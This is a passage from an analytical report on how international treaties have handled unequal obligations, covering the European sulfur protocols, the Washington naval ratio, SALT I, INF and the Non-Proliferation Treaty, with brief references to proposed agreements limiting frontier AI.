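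Other treaties could copy Montreal's different deadlines with a shared end point more easily than its other features. *Equity Lessons from Multilateral Regimes for the New Climate Agreement* (Joffe, Waskow and colleagues, 2013) concludes that differences in timing have worked well in several treaties. Under Montreal, the lighter duties were temporary, and the parties could shorten them. When a meeting of the parties adopts a tighter schedule for a chemical already covered, it binds every member six months later without ratification. The parties used this procedure to move developing countries' deadline for HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs, from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Kyoto's targets could not change without a new round of ratification. But Montreal's grace period had attracted few countries before the Fund existed, so timing alone does not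 explain the protocol's success.

HFCs offer the closest thing to a test of treaty design, because both treaties have covered them. China refused a limit on HFCs under Kyoto, but under the Kigali Amendment it accepted one with a baseline, a later schedule than developed countries have, and money to help it comply. Treaty design was not the only difference, since China was far richer in 2016 than in 1997 and companies had developed better substitutes. HFCs are also much easier to replace than coal or oil.

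## Ceilings set by national cost and damage: Europe's air and climate agreements

Unlike Kyoto's negotiators, who had no formula for setting national targets, European governments fighting acid rain used a computer model to calculate a separate emissions limit for each country. Their earlier treaty had required equal percentage cuts in the same pollutant, so the two European treaties are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of unequal duties.

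The pollutant was sulfur dioxide, which comes mostly from burning coal and oil. Wind can carry it hundreds of miles before it falls as acid rain and damages lakes and forests. *The Large Combustion Plant Directive* (Ramus 1991) reproduces estimates from the early 1980s that 70 percent of the sulfur Britain emitted left the country, and that more than 90 percent of the sulfur that fell on Norway came from abroad.

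### The equal cut of 1985

In Helsinki in 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol to cut their sulfur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. For many of them this was easy. Forster (2010), in *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities*, reports that ten countries had already exceeded the 30 percent cut by 1985.

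Britain, the largest emitter in western Europe, stayed out of the Helsinki Protocol, as did Poland, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland. Yet in 1984 the British government had announced that it aimed to cut emissions by 30 percent by the end of the 1990s, according to a parliamentary debate in Hansard (1988). Its objection to the protocol was therefore partly about the deadline, and it might have joined if the deadline had been a few years later.

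Britain also disliked the base year because its emissions had fallen sharply in the 1970s and it got no credit for the fall. An opposition member replied that the fall came mainly from industrial decline, natural gas and higher oil prices, not from government policy.

### How the model produced national ceilings

The second sulfur treaty, signed in Oslo in June 1994, started from the damage. Its central concept is the critical load, which is the most pollution that an ecosystem can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists know. Førsund (1999), in *Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution*, describes how a model called RAINS turned critical loads into national limits:

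1. The modelers divided Europe into about 700 squares, each 150 kilometers across, and treated countries and some sea areas as 38 sources of pollution.
2. From weather records and measurements, they estimated what share of each source's sulfur lands in each square. The deposition in a square is then the sum of (share × emissions) over all sources, plus a background amount from elsewhere.
3. They gave each square a critical load low enough to protect 95 percent of its ecosystem area.
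4. Reaching the critical load everywhere would have cost too much, so they aimed to close 60 percent of the gap. A square that receives 20 units and has a critical load of 5 has a gap of 15, so its target is 20 − 0.6 × 15 = 11.
5. For each country, they listed the available measures, such as low-sulfur coal and equipment that removes sulfur from chimney gases, in order of cost per ton.
6. The computer then searched for the set of national emissions that met the target in every square at the lowest total cost.

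Suppose 10 percent of one country's sulfur lands in a fragile square, but only 2 percent of another's does. A ton cut in the first country helps that square five times as much. If no other square matters, the first country should keep cutting under the cheapest plan until its last ton costs five times as much to cut as the second country's. Weitzman's uniform carbon price makes the last ton cost the same everywhere, which suits carbon dioxide because, unlike sulfur, it does the same harm per ton wherever it is emitted.

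The table shows some of the national ceilings in the protocol's annex. Emissions are in thousands of tons a year, and the percentages compare each ceiling with 1980 emissions.

| Country | 1980 emissions | 1990 emissions | Ceiling for 2000 | Change by 2000 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7,494 | 5,803 | 1,300 | −83% | −87% by 2005 |
| Sweden | 507 | 130 | 100 | −80% | None |
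| United Kingdom | 4,898 | 3,780 | 2,449 | −50% | −70% by 2005, −80% by 2010 |
| Poland | 4,100 | 3,210 | 2,583 | −37% | −47% by 2005, −66% by 2010 |
| Spain | 3,319 | 2,316 | 2,143 | −35% | None |
| Greece | 400 | 510 | 595 | +49% | +45% by 2005, +43% by 2010 |

In principle, negotiators had to agree on only one number, the percentage of the gap to close, and the model then calculated unequal national shares from it. Weitzman had expected such formulas to fail because governments would haggle over the national coefficients. Here governments had less to haggle over, because the coefficients came largely from wind patterns and engineering costs.

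The ceilings still did not follow the model exactly. *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) calls them a "first step" and requires any party whose ceiling does not match the model's allocation for closing 60 percent of the gap to "make every effort to undertake revised obligations". Negotiators would probably not have needed that clause if every country had accepted its modeled share.

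One likely reason is that the model minimized Europe's total cost without accounting for which countries could afford it or would benefit. A country could face a large share of that cost because its sulfur fell on another country's lakes. The preamble acknowledges that any such policy would burden the former communist economies heavily, but the treaty offered them only help with exchanging technology, not a fund like the Montreal Protocol's.

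The treaty made it easy for new countries to volunteer. The parties could add a country and its ceiling to the annex by consensus, a simpler procedure than Belarus had under Kyoto, and the change took effect 90 days after notification.

### Who joined, and what changed their minds

*Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007) lists which of 30 European countries had ratified each sulfur treaty in time to affect its data, which end in 2002. Thirteen had ratified both Helsinki's equal cut and Oslo's national ceilings. Britain, Spain, Greece and Ireland had refused the equal cut but ratified the ceilings. Portugal and Poland had ratified neither, although Poland had signed at Oslo. Russia and Bulgaria had ratified only the equal cut.

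Four of the five western European holdouts thus joined the Oslo protocol. Greece's separate ceiling let its emissions rise, which probably mattered a great deal in its decision to join. Spain, which had turned down a 30 percent cut, accepted one of 35 percent, but its emissions were already 30 percent below 1980 levels by 1990.

Britain accepted a much larger cut than the one it had refused nine years earlier, but it also got more time to make it. By then the British government had accepted that its power stations were harming Scandinavian lakes, and European law already required it to clean up large plants. Comparing the two treaties therefore does not isolate the effect of unequal duties.

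Russia is a counterexample. It did not ratify, even though the ceiling for its European territory in 2000 was 4.44 million tons, barely below the 4.46 million emitted there in 1990.

### Higher ambition or existing plans

On paper, Oslo's targets were far more demanding than Helsinki's. Forster cites an average cut of 50.8 percent from 1980 levels, compared with Helsinki's minimum of 30 percent. But by 1990 Sweden had already cut its emissions by 74 percent, against a target of 80 percent. Germany still had to cut its emissions by 78 percent from their 1990 level, though West Germany had already passed a strict law on large plants in 1983.

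In *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, Finus and Tjotta (2003) made the comparison more systematically. They calculated how much each country would have cut in its own interest without a treaty, which is the starting point for A and B in the two-party model. They also calculated the cuts that would have been best for all the countries together. Against these two benchmarks, Oslo was "not the great leap forward". The result depends on uncertain estimates of what cleaner air is worth to each country, but it fits the 1990 figures.

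They also found that governments could not have achieved more ambitious targets, because the incentive to free ride was too strong. So timid or unskilled bargaining does not fully explain Oslo's modest targets. The treaty did little to deter free riding. A committee could report on a country that missed its ceiling and recommend a response, but the treaty specified no penalty.

Measured emissions give no clearer support for unequal duties. Aakvik and Tjøtta compared changes in emissions from 1960 to 2002 between countries that ratified the treaties and those that did not. Their 2007 version estimated that Helsinki reduced emissions by about 3 percent a year and Oslo by about 4 percent. To test whether chance could produce such numbers, they created 1,000 sets of imaginary treaties with randomly chosen members. The estimates for the real treaties stood out under some ways of drawing the members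 but not others. In the published version, *Do collective actions clear common air* (2011), they allowed each country its own changing trend in emissions and found no significant effect of either treaty.

Separate ceilings seem to have let countries with very different plans sign one treaty, mostly without changing those plans. An equal cut for every country would probably have done no better, and it might have been set at zero if Greece had needed to agree to it.

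### The 1988 directive on large combustion plants

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, also moved from an equal cut to separate ones, within a single negotiation. In December 1983 the European Commission, its executive body, proposed that every member cut sulfur dioxide by 60 percent from 1980 levels by 1995. The proposal closely followed the new West German law. German industry had lobbied for Community-wide rules because it did not want to bear the cost alone.

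Every member had to agree to the plan, and Britain led the opposition, joined at first by Luxembourg, Greece and Ireland. Large plants produced 76 percent of British sulfur dioxide, and most British electricity came from coal. France could support the plan cheaply because it was already replacing coal with nuclear power. A British minister later told Parliament that the original plan would have meant fitting sulfur-removal equipment to perhaps nine more power stations, at an extra cost of over £2 billion.

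Ramus's history only partly supports Hovi and Sprinz's account of how the other governments isolated Britain. In 1984 and 1985 the Commission did promise the other opponents temporary exemptions if they agreed. But Spain and Portugal, which both wanted to burn more coal, joined the Community in January 1986. This gave Britain new potential allies, so isolating it no longer made sense.

Successive governments, each chairing the talks for six months, then loosened the common rule:

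- The Dutch proposed separate national targets based on "objective criteria".
- Britain suggested basing them on what each government could accept politically, and allowing more time.
- The Belgians took new plants out of the national totals and adjusted the base line for countries that had built plants since 1980.
- The Danes allowed still more time and set targets close to what governments already planned.

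The members agreed on the directive in June 1988, under German chairmanship, and adopted it that November. Britain accepted cuts of 20 percent by 1993, 40 percent by 1998 and 60 percent by 2003. In the preamble, the European Union (1988) justified the national ceilings on the basis of "comparable effort", with allowance for each member's situation. Spain got a temporary exemption from the sulfur standard for new plants because it needed a lot of new generating capacity.

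Accounts differ on how much the directive changed. The energy researcher Jim Skea wrote that it had "little more than codified" most members' existing plans. Ramus thinks this may be too harsh, because governments made some of those plans while expecting a directive. The British minister said the targets required substantial further work. His opponents pointed out that British emissions in 1986 were already 20 percent below their 1980 level, so the first step required no further cuts. But the national electricity board put the cost of the later steps at about £400 million and the environment department put it at £600 million, so the directive probably pushed Britain somewhat beyond its plans.

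Separate ceilings made a deal possible, but Britain also had its own reason to drop its opposition in 1988. It was about to privatize its electricity industry, and Ramus suggests that the government wanted certainty about future costs.

The result was weak compared with the Commission's proposal. But that proposal had failed for more than four years to win the unanimous support it needed, and Spain and Ireland objected even to the principle of limiting their total emissions. An equal cut that every member would accept could hardly have reached the 60 percent that Britain promised, or the 70 percent required of Germany and three others.

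### Sharing the Kyoto target

The European Union's 15 members again used unequal duties to divide their joint Kyoto target. The German environment agency's *Greenhouse gas burden sharing within the European Union* explains that they based the division on a model called the Triptych approach, which built up each country's allowance from separate calculations for electricity, heavy industry, and the rest of the economy, including homes and transport. A country with many coal plants, for example, could cut emissions more cheaply than one that already relied on nuclear power.

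In March 1997 the EU members provisionally agreed on shares of a proposed 15 percent cut. At Kyoto they accepted an 8 percent cut covering six gases rather than three. The Netherlands, which had brokered the first deal, then asked for a lighter share, according to Coss. The members had to bargain again because they had not agreed on a rule for rescaling their shares. They finished in June 1998 at what European Voice called an "extremely bad-tempered all-night meeting".

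European Sources Online lists the old and new figures. Germany's cut fell from 25 to 21 percent and the Netherlands' from 10 to 6. Britain, the holdout of the 1980s, raised its cut from 10 to 12 percent. Ireland's permitted increase shrank from 15 to 13 percent. The final targets ranged from a 28 percent cut for Luxembourg to a 27 percent increase for Portugal.

The group did better than it promised. The European Commission reports that the 15 members cut their emissions by 11.7 percent, not counting forests or purchased credits. Some of this was luck, because East German industry had collapsed after reunification and Britain had switched from coal to gas for reasons that had little to do with the climate. But the sharing deal held, and it let poorer members join a binding target while their economies grew.

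### What two rivals would lack

*European Experiences with Burden Sharing in Climate Change*, a study by advisers to the Dutch negotiators of 1997, warns of "substantial differences" between the European negotiations and later global talks. Negotiations between two military rivals would differ even more from the European case.

European governments trusted their data because they had produced it together. They began measuring how air pollution travels in 1972, more than twenty years before Oslo, and later agreed to share the cost of monitoring. Førsund notes that information on national costs was scarce before the treaty talks, and that most governments probably learned their own costs in full only by taking part. This weakened the incentive to delay that Harstad describes, because a country could not easily pretend that its costs were much higher than its neighbors'.

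Rivalry does not rule out shared data, since the Soviet Union and East Germany joined the Helsinki Protocol during the Cold War. But sulfur figures have little military value, and other countries can check them at their own monitoring stations. Rivals would find it much harder to share data on a technology that they want to keep secret and that leaves no trace abroad.

Community members also dealt with each other constantly on trade, farming, budgets and other matters. A government that blocked one proposal would soon need its partners' help with another. The Commission and each new chair could keep redrafting a stalled text, and nobody had to treat a compromise as a concession to an enemy. Rivals may trade heavily, but each may worry that the other will use those ties against it.

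The clearest gap is the lack of a common court. The Commission can take a member that breaks a directive to the European Court of Justice. Under Oslo, a dispute went to a court or an arbitrator only if both sides had accepted one, and otherwise ended in a conciliator's recommendation. Two rivals would probably be in the same position as Oslo's parties, among whom Finus and Tjotta found that free riding ruled out deeper cuts. Each rival would have to rely on its own ability to detect cheating and respond to it.

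Europe could also be lenient because most of the countries with the lightest duties were small. Greece and Ireland together produced less than 4 percent of the Community's sulfur dioxide in 1980, excluding Spain and Portugal. Letting them emit more made little difference to the total, and Germany had already decided to clean up its own plants. When only two large rivals sign a treaty, a lenient limit for one of them covers a large part of the problem, and the other has to accept the result.

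## Unequal limits between military rivals

Arms treaties are a harder test of unequal duties than Europe's air-pollution agreements were, because each party must consider what the other could do with a larger allowance. Military rivals have still signed treaties with unequal limits several times. One of these treaties lasted only five years, while another has been in force since 1970.

### The Washington ratio

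After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building battleships they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three powers scrap many ships, build no new capital ships for ten years, and fix the tonnage of their fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3.

The ratio depended on what one counted. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5. By that count, Hughes was asking Britain to give up a large lead and Japan to drop from about 70 percent of American strength to 60. Britain agreed because it expected to come third in a naval arms race with the other two.

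Oh (2025) explains in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* that Japan wanted 70 percent of American tonnage rather than 60 because its planners thought an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 percent larger than the defending one. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be about 43 percent larger than Japan's (100/70), and Japan could expect to hold it off. At 60 percent, the American fleet would be 67 percent larger. The American navy wanted 60 because its assessment was much the same. No ratio could satisfy both navies, since they disagreed about whether an American attack across the Pacific should be able to succeed.

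The negotiators got around this by adding a second subject, naval bases. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60 percent in return for a freeze on bases in much of the Pacific. The treaty (text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) barred new fortifications in American possessions such as the Philippines and Guam, in Hong Kong, and on outlying Japanese islands such as Formosa. It exempted Hawaii, and the line of longitude it set as the boundary for British possessions left out Singapore. An American fleet would have to fight far from any well-equipped base, so Japan recovered some of the security it had lost by accepting less tonnage. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap.

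The Americans knew roughly how far Japan would go. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, their code-breakers read Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports about what it would take to get agreement on 60 percent. Japan therefore had less to gain from the kind of delay Harstad describes, and the conference took about 90 days.

Kato also considered what would happen without a treaty. He said in December 1921 that Japan had great difficulty paying for its own building program, could not cope with further American expansion, and could borrow only from the United States. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he also saw a benefit in the Americans having to shrink their own fleet. A 60 percent ratio was worse than Japan's position in 1921 but probably better than its position would have been after a ten-year arms race.

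### How Japan received it

Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, who disagreed with the navy minister, declared that "war with America starts today!" But Oh argues that most Japanese leaders accepted a smaller navy because the treaty placed Japan among the leading Western powers and because they wanted to save money. Military spending fell from 47.8 percent of the government's budget in 1920 to 28.4 percent in 1930.

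Naval officers in the other countries were unhappy too. Some retired American officers complained that the freeze on bases would stop the navy from protecting the Philippines. But opposition grew most dangerously in Japan. Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how staff officers turned against the navy ministry's policy during the 1920s.

In 1930 a conference in London extended the limits to cruisers and other smaller warships. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American level and got 69.75 percent overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. To soften this, the United States agreed to build its heavy cruisers slowly enough that Japan would still have 72.2 percent as many in 1935. Crowds cheered the returning Japanese delegates at Tokyo Station, but the navy's leaders objected to the treaty. Kato Kanji tried to get the emperor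 to block it, and the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes the navy's claim that signing it had violated the emperor's right of supreme command. Later that year a gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through. Hamaguchi died after months of illness.

### Whether inequality caused Japan's exit

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty after two years, the earliest date the treaty allowed. It asked instead for a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all three navies. Its foreign ministry called the "inferior ratio" harmful to national prestige and a source of "permanent and profound discontent", as United Press Association's *Full Security* reported. Japanese delegates left the next naval conference in January 1936 when the others refused parity.

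Some Japanese officials linked the ratio to race. Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, told an American diplomat in 1934 that his countrymen resented the 1924 American immigration law, which excluded them, and saw the naval ratio as another sign that they were considered inferior. President Franklin Roosevelt thought this complaint was a "smoke screen".

The timing counts against inequality as the main cause of Japan's withdrawal. Japan had accepted 60 percent in 1922, stayed in after the immigration law, and signed again in 1930 on somewhat better terms. According to Oh, Japan's domestic politics then changed. The depression of 1930–31 discredited the leaders who had defended both balanced budgets and naval limits. Young officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in 1932, and in 1933 and 1934 the navy minister forced out senior officers who supported the treaties. By December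 1934, the decision to leave was causing "great rejoicings" in the navy, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934).

Japan's aims had also grown. It had seized Manchuria in 1931, and the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, believed that many officers wanted control of China and Southeast Asia. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), he noted that the Japanese press insisted the country could not defend itself without parity, while boasting that Japan's navy could already beat the American one. The U.S. Naval Institute adds that economic thinking had changed. Governments in the 1920s thought cutting arms spending would promote prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they thought deficit spending would, even if it went to warships. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, attributes part of the breakdown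 to a system that covered only some regions and technologies.

Equal limits would not have solved the problem either. The United States and Britain had to spread their fleets over several oceans, while Japan could keep its own close to home. The Spectator (1935) therefore argued that Japan's version of equality would give it "unchallenged supremacy in the Western Pacific". The American delegate Norman Davis similarly said in January 1936 that a common upper limit was still a ratio, but one that ignored the parties' different needs, according to a newspaper report preserved by Papers Past. The 1985 sulfur protocol raised the same difficulty, because an identical rule had very unequal effects.

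The inequality probably made the treaty easier to attack. Kato Kanji's faction could reduce a complicated bargain to one insulting number, and the freeze on bases that Japan had received in return was harder to explain to the public. But the grievance was at least twelve years old when Japan acted on it, and a government planning further conquests would have found almost any binding naval limit inconvenient. A ratio of 70 percent in 1922 might have weakened the treaty's opponents, but it probably would not have kept Japan in the treaty after 1934, when the navy wanted parity.

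Japan's exit has also made the treaty a warning for later negotiators. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes binding limits on AI, argues that the treaty left members that complied with navies designed around rules their adversary no longer followed. That is partly right, but in 1934 the United States had not built all the ships the treaty allowed, and Grew was urging it to do so quickly. Congress, rather than the treaty, was responsible for that shortfall.

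### Fewer launchers for the United States

In May 1972, fifty years after the Washington conference, the United States accepted the lower limit in an interim agreement with the Soviet Union, signed at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The agreement froze each side's long-range missile launchers for five years at about the number it had already built or was building.

| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
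|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, before any replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| On submarines, after replacing older missiles | 710 | 950 |

A side could go above its initial submarine figure only by retiring an older launcher for each new one, so the totals stayed the same. Under those totals, the Soviet Union could have 38 percent more launchers than the United States.

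The agreement left out several American advantages. The United States had begun to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. The Soviet Union had not yet mastered this, so the United States had more than twice as many warheads on its long-range forces. It also had about three times as many long-range bombers, along with nuclear-armed aircraft based in Europe and Asia, and its British and French allies had weapons of their own. The freeze had little effect on the United States, which had no plans to add launchers during those five years, while the Soviet Union was adding them every year. A companion treaty on missile defenses, signed the same day, set equal limits.

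Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, objected that the American advantages might not last. Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads each, so once Soviet engineers caught up, the Soviet Union would have both more launchers and more warheads. He proposed an amendment asking the president to ensure that any later treaty did not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 and then approved the agreement by 88 to 2. Like the Byrd-Hagel resolution on climate, the amendment set a condition for the next treaty, but Jackson wanted equal limits, while Byrd said explicitly that he did not.

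Jackson was right about the technology. The Soviet Union tested missiles with multiple warheads in 1973, when the agreement still had four years to run. The American lead had compensated for the lower ceiling, but nothing in the agreement preserved that lead. Japan's compensation, the freeze on Pacific bases, was more secure because it was part of the treaty and would last as long as the ratio did.

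Later negotiators adopted the equal limits Jackson had asked for. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union gave up its demand to count American aircraft based in Europe. Those numbers became the basis of the SALT II treaty of 1979, though the treaty was still not fully equal, because only the Soviet Union could keep its 308 largest missiles. Jackson opposed SALT II despite the equal totals, and the Senate set it aside without a vote after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

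### Unequal cuts to an equal zero

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set equal limits that required unequal reductions. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union accounted for 69 percent of the missiles and an even larger share of the warheads, because the main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads and each American missile carried one.

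President Ronald Reagan proposed a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles in 1981, when the Soviet Union had hundreds in place and the United States had none in Europe. The Soviet Union refused because it would have given up deployed weapons in exchange for the cancellation of a planned American deployment. NATO began deploying American missiles in late 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. When they returned in 1985, both sides had missiles to remove.

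Counting missiles also understates what the Soviet Union got. American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, while an SS-20 could not reach most of the United States, so a Soviet leader might reasonably have given up more than two missiles for each American one. Mikhail Gorbachev also had other reasons to agree, since he wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West.

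Zero had practical advantages over any other limit. It gave the negotiators an obvious number to settle on, and it made inspection easier, because a single missile of a banned type was evidence of a violation. Neither government had to defend at home a ceiling permanently lower than its rival's. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, and it helped that the Soviet Union was destroying more missiles.

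The treaty's equal limit of zero did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, where the United States was strong, or British and French weapons, which the Soviet Union had long wanted to include. China was not a party and built a large force of the kinds of missiles the treaty banned. The United States withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that the treaty restricted the United States in Asia while China was free to build. In the treaty's 31 years, neither side gave the unequal cuts as its main reason for wanting to leave.

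### Two classes of state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has a more basic inequality than any of these, because it prohibits most countries from having weapons that five others may keep for now. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. No other country can graduate into this class, so the two classes can merge only if the five disarm.

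Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith toward ending the arms race and toward nuclear disarmament. Many also benefit from their neighbors making the same promise, though the treaty does not list this as a concession. Some, such as Japan and West Germany, joined under the protection of American nuclear weapons.

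The treaty has 191 parties by the United Nations' count. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and India has always called the division discriminatory. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Otherwise the arrangement has held, and in 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ended, the parties extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear countries gave up some bargaining power by agreeing to this, because they could no longer threaten not to renew.

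The non-nuclear states have complained since then that the five nuclear-weapon states have not done their part. A conference document published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" on disarmament in 2000 and that progress has now stalled. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, so the commitment to disarm in Article VI has been partly met. But most of that reduction came from American and Russian decisions and bilateral treaties, and all five are modernizing their arsenals. Article VI commits them only to continue negotiating, with no deadline, while the non-nuclear states have the equivalent of a fixed schedule under the Montreal Protocol.

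The treaty's members review it every five years or so. The 2026 conference in New York ended on May 22 without an agreed outcome, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused to be named, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

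*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, which would mean that the two classes of duty were not to blame. The disarmament negotiations suggest that they may have played some part. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared from successive drafts, including calls for no first use, a successor to the last American-Russian arms treaty, and a halt to producing material for bombs. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments, despite their other quarrels. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* criticizes the conference for missing a chance to correct an existing "disarmament deficit".

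The non-nuclear countries came close to accepting a text that required little of the five nuclear-weapon states, but a dispute over Iran blocked it. The treaty's legal duties remain in force without an agreed document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, warned the five not to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless. Very few countries have tried to leave so far, however, which suggests that most still value their neighbors' restraint more than they resent the five.

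### China's demand that the largest arsenals shrink first

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state, but China wants obligations to differ among the nuclear-weapon states as well. It holds that the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, must make deep cuts before it joins any negotiations on reductions. At the start of 2025, outside estimates put Russia's military stockpile at about 4,300 warheads, the United States' at 3,700 and China's at 600.

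In 1982 China told the United Nations that it would join in limiting nuclear weapons once the two superpowers had stopped testing and producing them and had cut their arsenals by half. Both have since cut by much more than half, though they continue to modernize. China now asks for further "drastic" reductions without saying how low the two would have to go, so it is hard to tell whether it is setting a real condition or politely refusing.

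The United States has wanted China in the talks since at least 2019. In 2020 Fu Cong, a senior Chinese arms-control official, replied that China would gladly take part if the Americans came down to its level. This resembles Japan's 1934 proposal for a common upper limit. In both cases the smaller power wanted equal limits at a low level, and the larger power saw no reason to give up its lead.

The dispute became more pressing in February 2026, when New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired. At the review conference in April, the American official Christopher Yeaw criticized China's buildup, accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and argued that all five nuclear-weapon states share the duty to disarm. Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, answered that the United States had "special and primary responsibilities"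 as the holder of the largest arsenal and was trying to shift them onto others. He said China had "no interest" in the proposed talks. In May, France and Britain joined the United States in calling for all five to negotiate.

Both arguments resemble the ones that China and Senator Byrd made about emissions. China's case is weaker than in 1982 because its arsenal has grown quickly, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. But the United States still has about six times as many as China, and it has not said publicly what ratio it would accept. Freezing present stockpiles would leave China with 16 percent of the American level, far below the 60 percent that Japan came to resent.

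### Which inequalities rivals accepted

| Agreement | Who took the lower limit or gave up more | What they got | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Japan | A freeze on Pacific bases and an end to a race it could not afford | Until the end of 1936 |
| SALT I, 1972 | United States | A halt to Soviet launcher growth, while keeping its lead in warheads and bombers | Five years, after which both sides kept to it informally |
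| INF, 1987 | Soviet Union | Removal of American missiles that could reach it within minutes | Until 2019 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States without nuclear weapons | Neighbors' restraint, civilian technology and a promise of disarmament | Still in force |

In the first three agreements, the party with the lower limit or larger cut could cite something else that made the deal tolerable. Rivals seem able to accept unequal numbers if they think the wider military balance is acceptable. This makes such deals fragile, because the treaty fixes the numbers while technology and politics keep changing the rest of the balance.

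Equal treatment does not explain how long the agreements lasted, since the most unequal of them, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has lasted longest. Most countries without nuclear weapons could not easily have built them or did not want to, so the treaty required them to give up an option they valued less than their neighbors' restraint. By contrast, Japan in 1934 and the United States in 1972 were actively competing in the weapons being limited, and each had an armed service or a legislature watching the ratio of its forces to its rivals'.

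Four treaties are a small sample, and they include only cases in which rivals reached a deal. China's refusal to negotiate is at least as relevant as the deals that Japan and the Soviet Union signed. The Soviet Union and the United States were also roughly equal overall when they agreed to limits, so SALT I is weak evidence about a state that is clearly behind.

None of the four had a good way to adjust an unequal limit as the parties' strength changed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed the Washington treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements as possible precedents, and found that none set out the conditions under which it would end entirely. The Washington powers could revise their numbers only at another conference, and the one in 1930 nearly brought down Japan's government. SALT I avoided the problem by expiring after five years,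 before the Soviet Union had fully caught up in warheads. The INF Treaty avoided it by setting the limit at zero for both sides. Neither solution would work for long between the United States and China, because a short agreement would soon return them to the same dispute, and neither country is close to accepting a limit of zero.

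## What makes unequal duties seem fair

People call a rule legitimate either because good arguments justify it or because the people it binds accept it. A rule can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 different duties from all others. That division is hard to defend in principle, but almost every country has kept to the treaty. There is a strong moral argument for giving every person on Earth an equal right to emit greenhouse gases, but both American and Chinese respondents disliked the idea in a survey.

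Scholars disagree about how much a climate treaty's success depends on seeming fair. Stone cites writers who consider it almost self-evident that a treaty must seem fair to work. He also cites David Victor, who doubts that fairness had much influence on the climate talks, and an economic review that found no substantial analysis showing that a fairer division of costs would bring in more countries.

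### Four grounds for unequal duties

Many defenders of unequal climate duties start from who caused the damage. Ajay Mathur, an Indian negotiator, said in 2015 that the original division separated countries responsible for historic emissions from those that were not, and that the numbers "haven't really changed" (quoted in the Center for Progressive Reform's *What Will 'Common But Differentiated Responsibility' Mean After Paris?*).

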